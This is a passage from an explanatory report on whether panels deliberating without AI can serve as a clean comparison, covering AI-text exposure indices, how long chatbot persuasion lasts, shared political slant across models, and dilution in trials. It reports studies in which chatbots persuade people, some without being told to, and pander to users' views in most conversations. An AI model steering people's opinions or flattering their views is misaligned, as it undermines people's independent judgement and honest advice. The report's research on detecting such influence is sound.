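| **Ruth's index** | | **60** | **7.5%** | **4.5** |
| Daniel | AI search summaries | 15 | 100% | 15.0 |
| Daniel | Commercial websites | 30 | 29.5% | 8.9 |
| Daniel | National paper | 15 | 1.7% | 0.3 |
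| **Daniel's index** | | **60** | **40%** | **24.1** |

Daniel's exposure is more than five times Ruth's, and most of it comes from the quarter of his hour that we assume he spends on summaries. This is the figure an organiser knows least about. If Daniel spends only five minutes on summaries and the other ten on commercial websites, his index falls to 28 per cent. If he also sticks to well-known sites, where the AI share is closer to 12 per cent, it falls to about 16 per cent.

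Ruth's result depends more on the detector. If Pangram catches only 55 per cent of AI articles in newspapers, her index rises from 7.5 to about 13 per cent. But the calculation also counts mixed articles as entirely AI-written, which pushes her figure up. Her result also depends on the topic. If the panel's question is whether police should use live facial recognition, an editor could file a story about it under crime, where Pangram flagged 5 per cent of articles, or under technology, where it flagged 16 per cent.

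Even allowing for these uncertainties, both readers see some AI-shaped text. Ruth may never have opened a chatbot, and she could honestly tell an organiser that she avoids AI, but she would still read about four and a half minutes of AI-shaped text a day, or about 27 hours a year.

### What no detector sees

Detectors look for patterns in wording, so they miss AI's contribution to the work done before the writing. A reporter can ask a chatbot which of ten council documents is worth a story, what the main objections to a plan are and whom to interview, then write every word unaided. Pangram would label the article human-written, and it would probably be right about the prose. Daniel Trielli, a journalism professor quoted in the University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*, expects newsrooms to find uses for AI in analysing data, suggesting story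 ideas and tailoring content to different audiences. All of these can change what readers learn about an issue, even when a detector finds no AI writing.

Reporters can unknowingly publish AI-written text supplied by their sources. Russell and colleagues found a human-written article in the *Calexico Chronicle*, a California newspaper, that included a quotation about a school grant which Pangram identified as AI text. The reporter had probably received the quotation as a written statement. A detector that gives the whole article one label will classify it as human-written, even though the quotation may be the only part that makes an argument.

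The opposite error can occur when a writer works out an argument alone, asks a chatbot to smooth the English, and ends up with a text that a detector flags. Russell and colleagues note that they can't tell from a mixed label whether AI drafted the article or tidied it. Only the smoothed article raises the index, although for an organiser worried about steering it is much less of a problem than the one whose subject and objections a chatbot chose.

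Search engines and social media feeds use machine learning to decide what each person sees first. This selection is even harder to detect, because nothing in a post shows why it appeared. If Daniel finds all his commercial websites through a search engine, then AI has written or selected what he reads for 45 of his 60 minutes, or 75 per cent of his time, compared with the 40 per cent in the table. For someone who gets all their news from a ranked feed, the share is 100 per cent. An index that is close to 100 for most of the public can't help an organiser tell members apart.

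Ranked feeds were also common long before ChatGPT. An organiser who counts ranking as AI influence can't treat opinions from a 2019 survey as free of it, even though the respondents had read almost nothing written by AI.

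## How long AI's influence lasts after a person stops using it

An organiser can't work out from the amount of AI-shaped text a member has read how much of its influence is left when the panel opens. Daniel may have forgotten every AI summary he read last spring, or he may have got his view of facial recognition from one of them.

Carryover is the influence AI still has on a person after they stop using it. A washout is a period without AI before the panel begins, long enough for carryover to fade. Both terms come from drug trials in which each patient takes two treatments in turn, with a gap so that the first has left the body before doctors measure the effects of the second. Doctors can set the length of the gap by testing patients' blood, but panel organisers have to rely on follow-up surveys, in which researchers ask people the same questions again weeks or months after a conversation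 with a chatbot.

AI can change a person's opinions, skills or way of speaking. These changes may fade at different rates, and they don't matter equally to a panel.

### Political opinions and beliefs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated political statements, chatted for about nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. When the researchers surveyed people from the first experiment again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on their ratings remained.

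An American experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign had a similar result. More than 2,300 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* notes that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

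The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on ten British policy questions. The researchers surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months later. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not published a plan for the follow-up in advance, and about a third of the original participants didn't answer it, though AI's lead over the humans held after the researchers adjusted for the missing responses.

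AI's effects on feelings seem to fade faster than its effects on policy opinions. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, randomly assigned 1,104 Democrats to talk with a chatbot that either played a typical Republican or discussed cats and dogs. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked with the simulated Republican felt 0.46 standard deviations warmer towards real Republicans than the other group did. A week later the difference was 0.05, which could have been due to chance. In an earlier test with more than 3,800 people, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the effect of voice conversations on party preference was only 0.8 per cent after a week.

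Beliefs about facts may last longer. Costello and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT argue briefly with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and their belief fell by 20 per cent on average. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) report in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that this reduction had not changed significantly two months later.

### Moral judgements

Two small experiments on moral questions each followed up with participants after about two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. In the second round, participants discussed each dilemma with a chatbot before answering. One version of the chatbot argued from fixed rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a person, and the other argued for whatever did the most good. Immediately afterwards, the two groups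 differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they relied on rules and by 0.98 in how much they relied on outcomes. After two weeks, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers, although Lyu and colleagues chose the two-week interval partly to limit this. In a second experiment, they found that the shifts also affected people's opinions on public policy.

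Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a chatbot's influence had not faded after about two weeks. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For half of the scenarios, a chatbot then argued for leniency if a person's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. For the other half, a control chatbot discussed only neutral subjects. Among the 47 people who returned after 14 to 16 days, the average rating of acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it and 6.8 at the follow-up.

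The chatbot in that experiment always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate something twice. The control scenarios had an average rating of about 5.6, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the sample is small and the result needs repeating. Participants also rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one. If panel members are equally unaware of being persuaded, asking them whether AI has changed their minds will miss a lot of carryover.

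| Study | What AI changed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | 1 week | 11%, possibly none |
| Lyu and colleagues | Reliance on rules; on outcomes | 2 weeks | 59%; 74% |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of immoral acts | About 2 weeks | All |
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | Support for a candidate | 1 month | About a third |
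| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on policy | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in conspiracy theories | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on policy | 5–10 months | 14% |

Time alone doesn't explain these differences. Perhaps a conversation about a conspiracy theory supplies facts that settle the matter, whereas the news gives people new reasons to dislike the other party every day. This is a guess, because the experiments also used different chatbots, countries and scales. In most of them, researchers told the chatbot to persuade, so the immediate shifts are probably larger than an ordinary assistant would cause.

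How people accept advice might also affect how long its influence lasts. In three experiments on everyday dilemmas, Landes and colleagues found that a chatbot's recommendation was about as persuasive without reasons as with good ones, though absurd reasons could put people off. Psychologists generally find that opinions fade sooner when people adopt them without much thought, which would make a washout more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI's long, rapid messages might produce such short-lived changes, but AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

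### Errors that people keep making

People can also learn an AI's way of judging and apply it to cases that the AI never commented on. In Vicente and Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), 199 people judged whether images of invented tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on whether most cells were dark or light. Half of them saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which was always wrong about one type of sample and right about the rest. After 60 samples the recommendations stopped, and everyone judged 25 more without help. The people who had seen the recommendations misjudged the type of sample the AI had got wrong 18 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent in the control group. They also leaned towards the AI's mistake when dark and light cells were equally common, a case it had never advised on.

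In another experiment in the series, the error rate fell only slightly, from 37 per cent to 33 per cent, once people worked without the AI. Vicente and Matute describe this influence as long-term, but they tested people within a single session.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people who had been told that the AI might be wrong picked up less of its bias. But in the last of the three experiments, with 243 participants, people with AI support still made more errors than those who had worked alone throughout.

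*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Glickman and Sharot, studied the same process while the AI was still present. In one experiment, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Over 300 rounds, their own bias grew.

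*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) is the only one of these experiments to follow repeated use, which it did for four weeks. In each session, people judged whether information was true or false before, during and after help from a chatbot. The chatbot corrected their mistakes while they talked to it, but their accuracy on new items, which they judged alone later in the same session, fell from week to week. This gives some reason to doubt that people who had spent years checking claims with AI would arrive at a panel better at spotting false ones.

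### Skills

The best-known evidence that routine AI use can wear down a skill comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in a Lancet journal. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations and found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

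Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so seasonal changes, a different mix of patients or an existing trend might explain the fall, as the review notes.

A Norwegian trial gave a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before and 27.2 per cent after. Inexperienced doctors found more while using the software, and afterwards their results were not clearly different from those at the start. But the software had not helped the experienced doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it. The results are also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points among them, which would be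 close to the Polish figure.

The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while their centres used it routinely on others, much like a panel member who uses a chatbot all week but not at the assembly. The Norwegian doctors stopped using the software, which is closer to a washout.

Panel members also need to follow long documents and persist with hard questions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, the research on fraction problems discussed earlier, includes a reading experiment that is closer to a panel's work. Participants answered five exam-style reading questions with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had lost the AI got 76 per cent right, against 89 per cent for the control group. In the larger fraction experiment, those who had lost the AI scored 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent. People who had asked the AI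 for answers outright did worst, while those who had asked for hints scored 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the two kinds of user may have differed in other ways.

The researchers tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts hours or days. *Skinner's AI*, a critical post on the blog flyingpenguin, argues that they measured withdrawal. On this view, people used to instant answers did badly when the answers suddenly stopped, but their underlying ability was unchanged. The data can't settle this, but if the critic is right, a short break before the panel might be enough to restore members' performance. An organiser would still want to avoid taking AI away from heavy users on the morning of the first meeting.

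### Language

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks and podcasts after its release. The podcasts matter because people in conversation are less likely to be reading from a script.

This trend in speech doesn't show that anyone's opinions have changed. Supporters and opponents of facial recognition can both use the word "delve", and a speaker may have picked it up from a colleague or a podcast without ever using a chatbot. Since ChatGPT remained in use throughout, the trend also can't show what happens after people stop using it. An organiser who counted such words in a panel's transcripts would be measuring members' exposure to a style of speech, and might wrongly conclude that AI had changed their views.

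### Planning a washout

To plan a washout, an organiser needs to know how quickly carryover fades. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the same fraction of what remains disappears each day. Suppose that 40 per cent of a shift in opinion is left after 30 days, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. The share left after t days is then

share left = 0.4^(t/30)

The half-life, the time for half of the shift to disappear, is 30 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or about 23 days. If the organiser will accept 5 per cent of the original shift remaining, the washout has to last 30 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.4, or about 98 days.

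On these assumptions, a shift of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. The 2026 follow-up found a shift of 1.9 points, even though most people in it had spoken to the AI about ten months earlier. The two experiments used different chatbots and issues, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. A better description may be that most of the shift fades and a small part stays. The table compares simple decay with a version in which 14 per cent of the shift never fades and the rest has a half-life of about 17 days, chosen so that 40 per cent of the total shift remains after 30 days.

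| Days without AI | Everything fades | 14% never fades |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 40% |
| 60 | 16% | 22% |
| 98 | 5% | 16% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 14% |

If part of the shift lasts, no washout brings the remainder down to 5 per cent, and waiting from day 98 to day 300 removes only another two points. If the shift doesn't fade at all, as with belief in conspiracy theories over two months, a washout achieves nothing. An organiser can't distinguish these cases with one survey at 30 days, because both columns begin with the same figure. They would need at least one more survey, several months later.

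The calculation also starts from a single conversation. Suppose instead that a member discusses the panel's question with a chatbot once a week, and that each conversation shifts their opinion by the same amount. If these shifts add up and each fades with a half-life of 23 days, their total levels off after some months at about five times the effect of one conversation. After 98 days without AI, 5 per cent of that total remains, which is about a quarter of the effect of one new conversation. Real opinions would probably level off sooner, because a person who already agrees has little further to move. The total would also be smaller if different chatbots pushed in different directions.

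### What nobody has tested

No experiment has followed people through years of daily use. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future work, since they measured only what remained after a few short ones. Nobody knows whether such shifts accumulate, level off or become part of how a person thinks. On moral questions, the studies by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues stopped after about two weeks, with 171 people between them at the follow-up. Nobody has checked moral judgements months later, although organisers would most want to know this for a panel on a moral question.

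The persuasion experiments didn't test a strict washout either, because participants returned to ordinary life after the conversation and many presumably kept using chatbots. The figures measure how the effect of one conversation fades among people still exposed to AI. Someone who gave up AI entirely might recover faster or not at all.

Researchers could test this directly by paying a random half of several thousand regular users to stop using AI for six months, and asking both halves the same political and moral questions at the start and every month after. If the abstainers' answers moved steadily away from the others', the monthly results would show how long a washout needs to be. If the two groups' answers stayed similar, AI might never have influenced these people, its influence might not have faded, or the abstainers might still have been absorbing it from the news and their friends.

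## Whether different AI systems push people in the same direction

Many AI systems influence panel members through the news, their friends and their own chatbots, and the adviser that organisers want to test is only one of them. If these systems influence people in unrelated directions, earlier exposure adds random variation to members' opinions but hardly changes the panel's overall view. If they push people in the same direction as the adviser, even a panel that deliberates without AI will have moved towards the adviser's conclusions before it first meets.

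Suppose earlier AI use has shifted each of 99 panel members by five points on a 100-point scale. If each shift is equally likely to go up or down, the panel's average typically moves by about half a point (5 divided by the square root of 99). If every shift goes the same way, the average moves by five points. If 70 per cent of the shifts go one way and 30 per cent the other, the average moves by about two points.

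### Shared mistakes and similar answers

Two models may both answer a question correctly because they learned the same fact, but a shared mistake suggests they have something else in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because exam writers include tempting wrong answers.

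More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. This weakens the hope that competition between AI companies will make their systems' influences cancel out.

Most questions a panel discusses have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored how close the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. Different models' answers to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

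Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so much of the resemblance comes from answering the same question. Some convergence remained under this stricter test, since pairs of answers in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas did.

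Neither team compared the models' answers with people's. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but abandoned the data because they suspected that AI had written most of it. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did include human answers to creative tasks, and it found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

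### Writing with AI help

AI can also push people in the same direction when they use it to write. Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, recounts a 2024 study in which Doshi and Hauser showed that readers rated AI-assisted writers' stories as more creative, but the stories were more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. Changing the prompts and settings to make GPT-4 more varied did not remove the difference.

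*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes a later experiment in which some people wrote metaphors alone, some received ideas from AI, and others had AI polish their own ideas. The group that received AI ideas wrote the most similar metaphors, while polishing did not reduce variety. This is some evidence that a chatbot's involvement in an article matters less to a panel when it polished the writing than when it supplied the argument.

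Mikeda also reports that people often didn't notice their essays converging. Three panel members might independently bring the same argument from their chatbots, and the others could reasonably take this as a sign that the argument is good.

However, greater similarity does not by itself mean that opinion has shifted. A hundred essays on facial recognition can become more alike while the balance between support and opposition stays the same. To find the direction of any shift, researchers have to look at which side the models favour.

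### Political slant

*IssueBench* (2025) measured how often eight models wrote favourable, neutral or critical texts about 212 political issues, using 1,000 differently worded requests for each issue. On a scale from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (completely different), the largest difference between any two models was 0.02. On 17 of the 20 issues with data on American voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The models differed most clearly on Chinese politics, where Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote more favourably about China's political system than the others did.

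In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked more than 40 models survey questions that 60,000 Americans had answered. Every model leaned Democratic. The researchers also compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, the models were mostly near the political centre, and afterwards all three were close to strong Democrats. Companies use broadly similar methods at this stage, which may be why rival products lean the same way.

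Aldahoul and colleagues then took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, gave them to five other models, and had three AI judges label the answers liberal, conservative or neutral. The judges agreed with each other only modestly. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of models current in June 2026. A reporter judged their answers, of up to 30 words each, to more than two dozen political questions. The table compares the results. The *Post*'s figures for each model come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

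| Chatbot family | *Post* test: share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | Real questions: liberal minus conservative answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 80% | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 13 |
| Claude | 43% | 15 |
| Grok | 40% | 7 |
| Gemini | 7% | Not tested |
| Qwen | Not tested | 18 |
| Mistral | Not tested | 24 |

All the results lean left, but by very different amounts. The two tests rank the companies differently, and they used different versions of the models. The GPT answers in the last column came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gemini gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers to the *Post*. OpenAI and Google said that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products. The 30-word limit does leave little room to give both sides.

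*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which users perceived a leftward slant across various models and preferred neutral answers.

The averages also don't show differences between issues. Of eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues examined closely, Claude took the most conservative positions on abortion and Gemini on climate. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a German tool that matches people with political parties, and found that larger models leaned further left but that the language of the questions also changed the result. An organiser in Dublin or Berlin can't assume that an American average applies to the question before their panel.

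### Chatbots that follow the user

Chatbots also adapt to the person they are talking to. In the experiments behind *Framing the Narrative* (2026), every model with enough data to test shifted its answers to the left when told that the user was liberal and to the right when told that the user was conservative. *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots converged towards users' initial views in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations.

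Some companies' systems accommodate users' politics more than others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested chatbots with invented users who revealed their politics in small talk, then pressed for the chatbot's opinion on subjects from abortion to pineapple on pizza. GPT accommodated users of all kinds. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to take a position with most users, and Gemma refused with nearly all of them.

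If chatbots mostly agree with their users, they should widen the spread of opinion on a politically balanced panel, as Barnes's flattering assistant would, but leave the average roughly unchanged. Members of an AI-free panel could then arrive more divided, and comparing them with a panel that has an AI adviser would hide the same effect in the adviser.

There is also evidence that chatbots moderate people's views. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times*, quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, found that Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. On average, all four moved people away from extreme positions, even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics.

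### From similar answers to similar effects

A shared slant in what models write matters to a panel only if it changes what people think. The most direct test is *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), an experiment with 4,088 Americans. Participants rated policy proposals, talked with a model from one of six companies for about ten minutes, and rated the proposals again. A quarter of them, the control group, discussed travel instead. Participants liked some models much more than others, but the researchers found no overall significant difference in how the six models changed opinions.

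That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers spread participants over six models and twelve topics, so only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, and the study could easily have missed moderate differences between models. The average shifts also tended to follow those in earlier deliberative polls, where people discussed the same proposals with each other. Some of the shared direction may therefore come from arguments that a panel would find without AI, which wouldn't be steering.

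Aldahoul and colleagues found no detectable influence on people's views when they let models talk naturally. They had 1,523 Americans consider four topics, with a three-minute conversation on most of them, and chose the most left-leaning and most right-leaning models for each topic. People who talked with either kind were about as likely to support a proposal as people who had a balanced conversation or none, though the margin of error leaves room for a shift of a few points in either direction. Instructing the models to argue for a side raised their influence by more than ten points.

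An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), 695 of 935 registered voters exchanged five messages about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Nobody told the models to persuade, but all three favoured Biden, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The models were older and the conversations were about candidates rather than single proposals, but no experiment has shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

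### Could a shared direction make steering invisible?

A sceptic could use this evidence to argue against AI-free panels. Members have already seen the output of many AI systems, and those systems lean the same way as the adviser on the panel's question. Similar output has similar effects on readers, and the effects last until the panel meets. The AI-free panel therefore starts with the views the adviser would have led it to, so comparing it with a panel that used the adviser cannot reveal steering.

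Organisers can safely assume that the members of almost any panel have met AI output, although the audits of newspapers and websites suggest that the amount varies widely. AI systems lean the same way on average on American politics, but may not on a particular question. Organisers can easily check this before the panel begins. They can put the question many times to the adviser and to the most popular chatbots, both in neutral words and in the words each side uses, and see whether the answers favour the same conclusion.

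The weakest step in the argument is from similar output to similar effects. Aldahoul and colleagues found large differences in what models wrote but no detectable effect on people who talked with the models normally. Readers also respond differently. In the same experiment, people were persuaded less when a model argued against their own party. A panel member who distrusts chatbots may dismiss a chatbot's summary but accept the same sentences in the local paper. However, the effects of a three-minute conversation are a poor guide to the effects of years of reading, and no experiment has measured whether the AI text scattered through a person's news persuades them as a conversation does.

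Most shifts in policy opinion faded in the follow-up experiments, so the effects may also fade before the panel meets unless continued chatbot use renews them.

Even if every step holds, the conclusion is too strong, because steering would be invisible only if earlier exposure had moved members as far as the adviser would. An adviser that works on one question with a panel for months probably has more influence on that question than a year of news, so if both push the same way, the gap between the panels should shrink but not close. Organisers can still treat a gap as evidence of the adviser's influence, but finding no gap is much weaker evidence that the adviser is harmless.

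### When members use the adviser's own model at home

The problem is worst if most members of the AI-free panel use the model that the adviser runs on. In *IssueBench*, models of different sizes from the same family differed by less than 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, so if these members ask their own chatbots about the panel's question, they will probably get much the same default answer as the adviser's.

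But the adviser will not behave exactly like the chatbot at home, because the organisers give it instructions and documents. Li and colleagues, for instance, told their chatbot to stay neutral. Instructions can matter a great deal, judging by the ten-point difference that Aldahoul and colleagues found. Comparing the two panels could therefore still reveal steering from the adviser's instructions or documents. It would be much less likely to reveal steering from the underlying model, the kind organisers are least likely to have intended.

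Personalisation could reduce the overlap. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which writers who share one assistant drift towards a common style, while writers with personalised assistants can settle on different styles. Nobody has shown that opinions behave the same way, but if they do, panel members whose chatbots remember them would arrive with more varied influences than members who all use the same default version.

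Organisers could ask members which chatbots they use and pick an AI adviser from another company, but this would probably help little, because whether two models come from the same company has only a small effect on how many mistakes they share. Running two assisted panels with advisers that answer the panel's question differently would be more useful. If the panels' conclusions differed by more than chance would explain, the choice of model would be affecting the result, whichever chatbots members had used at home.

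## How contamination hides a difference between panels

If earlier AI use has moved the AI-free panel towards the adviser's conclusions, the gap between the two panels shrinks. Medical statisticians have worked out how much such a gap shrinks and how many more people researchers need to detect what remains.

### Dilution

Suppose an AI adviser raises support for a proposal from 50 to 60 per cent. Suppose also that 40 per cent of members on the AI-free panels had already discussed the question with a similar chatbot, which raised their support by the same amount. Support is then 60 per cent among these members and 50 per cent among the rest, so the AI-free panels finish at 54 per cent. The organisers measure a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

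Researchers call this dilution. If c is the share of the control group that the treatment has affected as fully as it affected the treated group, then

measured gap = (1 − c) × true gap

A smaller gap is harder to tell from luck. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so dilution multiplies the sample by

1 / (1 − c)²

With c at 0.4, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 / 0.36, or about 2.8. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the full 10-point difference, the organisers need about 385 members in each condition. To detect a 6-point difference, they need about 1,080. Both figures assume that members form their opinions separately, and the organisers need far more members if people deliberate together.

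Most medical trials can make up for some dilution by recruiting more people. Torgerson (2001), in *Contamination in trials*, gives the example of a trial that needs 116 people if no controls receive the treatment, 144 if 10 per cent do, 182 at 20 per cent and 236 at 30 per cent, about double the original number. Magill and colleagues found a median contamination of 13 per cent in mental health trials, which by the same formula requires about a third more people. Contamination in AI-free panels could be well above this range, since about half of American adults have used a chatbot, although many will never have asked it about the panel's question.

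Torgerson also points out that second-hand treatment is often weaker than direct treatment. If the earlier chatbot had moved those 40 per cent of members only half as far as the adviser, the gap would be 8 points instead of 6. The same applies to old conversations whose effects have mostly faded. In the longest persuasion follow-up, 14 per cent of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If 90 per cent of members had discussed the question with a chatbot that long ago and kept that share of the shift, the gap would shrink only from 10 points to 8.7.

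### When both panels have the same exposure

The dilution formula assumes that earlier exposure to the treatment makes no difference to people who then receive it. This is reasonable for a vaccine but may not hold for opinions. Random assignment gives both panels the same earlier exposure on average, so the gap between them depends on how the influence of that exposure combines with the adviser's.

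In the table, 50 per cent of people would support the proposal if AI had never influenced them, and the adviser alone would raise that to 60 per cent. Ambient exposure moves support by 4 points.

| How ambient influence combines with the adviser's | AI-free panel | Assisted panel | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no ambient influence | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| It adds to the adviser's | 54% | 64% | 10 points |
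| It uses up part of the adviser's | 54% | 60% | 6 points |
| It opposes the adviser, who overrides it | 46% | 60% | 14 points |

The two influences may add up when they rest on different considerations. For example, news stories might have made members worry about wrongful arrests, and the adviser might then bring up the cost of the cameras. In that case, comparing the panels shows the adviser's full effect, however much AI the members have met. But the comparison can't show that ambient AI has moved both panels by 4 points.

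The third row is more likely when the news and the adviser supply the same argument, because an argument that has already convinced someone can't convince them again. At that point the influence has saturated. If ambient exposure had moved everyone the full 10 points, both panels would finish at 60 per cent. Similar saturation may explain why, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the video groups caught up with the chatbot users during the discussion.

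Ambient influence can also make the adviser look stronger than it is. Members might have spent years with assistants that agreed with their opposition to the proposal, and the adviser might then talk them out of that opposition completely. The 14-point gap would then be larger than the adviser's effect on people with no earlier exposure. This happens only if the adviser overrides the earlier influence. If the two effects simply added up, the assisted panel would finish at 56 per cent and the gap would be 10 points again.

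All these gaps correctly measure what the adviser adds to ordinary exposure. The gaps of 6 and 14 mislead only organisers who want to know how the adviser would affect people free of AI influence. Organisers can't tell from the gap alone which row describes their panels.

### Why a small gap is more dangerous here

In most trials, dilution makes a useful treatment look useless, so patients miss out on it. Researchers running an AI panel are looking for harm, so dilution makes a harmful adviser look safe, and the government that commissioned the test goes on to use it.

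The incentives also differ. A drug company has good reason to keep its drug from control patients, because if they get hold of it, the drug appears to work less well and the company loses money. A company selling an AI adviser benefits from every lapse on the AI-free panel, so it can gain by being careless, without cheating.

Organisers can guard against this by reporting the largest effect consistent with their results. Suppose they have 1,080 independent members in each condition and find a gap of 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The real gap could then be as large as 6 points, although many reports would describe the result as no significant difference. If AI had fully affected up to 40 per cent of the control group, the true effect could be as large as 6 / 0.6, or 10 points. Organisers who had agreed beforehand to tolerate no more than 5 points would have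 to conclude that the test had not shown the adviser's effect to be within that limit.

### The prostate trial whose control group had the test

An American trial of prostate cancer screening shows how far a control group can drift toward the treatment being tested. The PSA test measures a blood protein that can be a sign of prostate cancer, and by the early 1990s many American doctors were already offering it. The Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial was meant to show whether yearly testing saved lives. *Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial* (Andriole, Crawford and colleagues, 2009) describes how researchers randomly assigned 76,693 men at ten centres between 1993 and 2001. Half were offered a yearly PSA test for six years, and the other half received usual care. After seven years, 50 men in the screening group and 44 in the control group had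 died of prostate cancer. The death rate was 1.13 times as high with screening, but the uncertainty range was 0.75 to 1.70.

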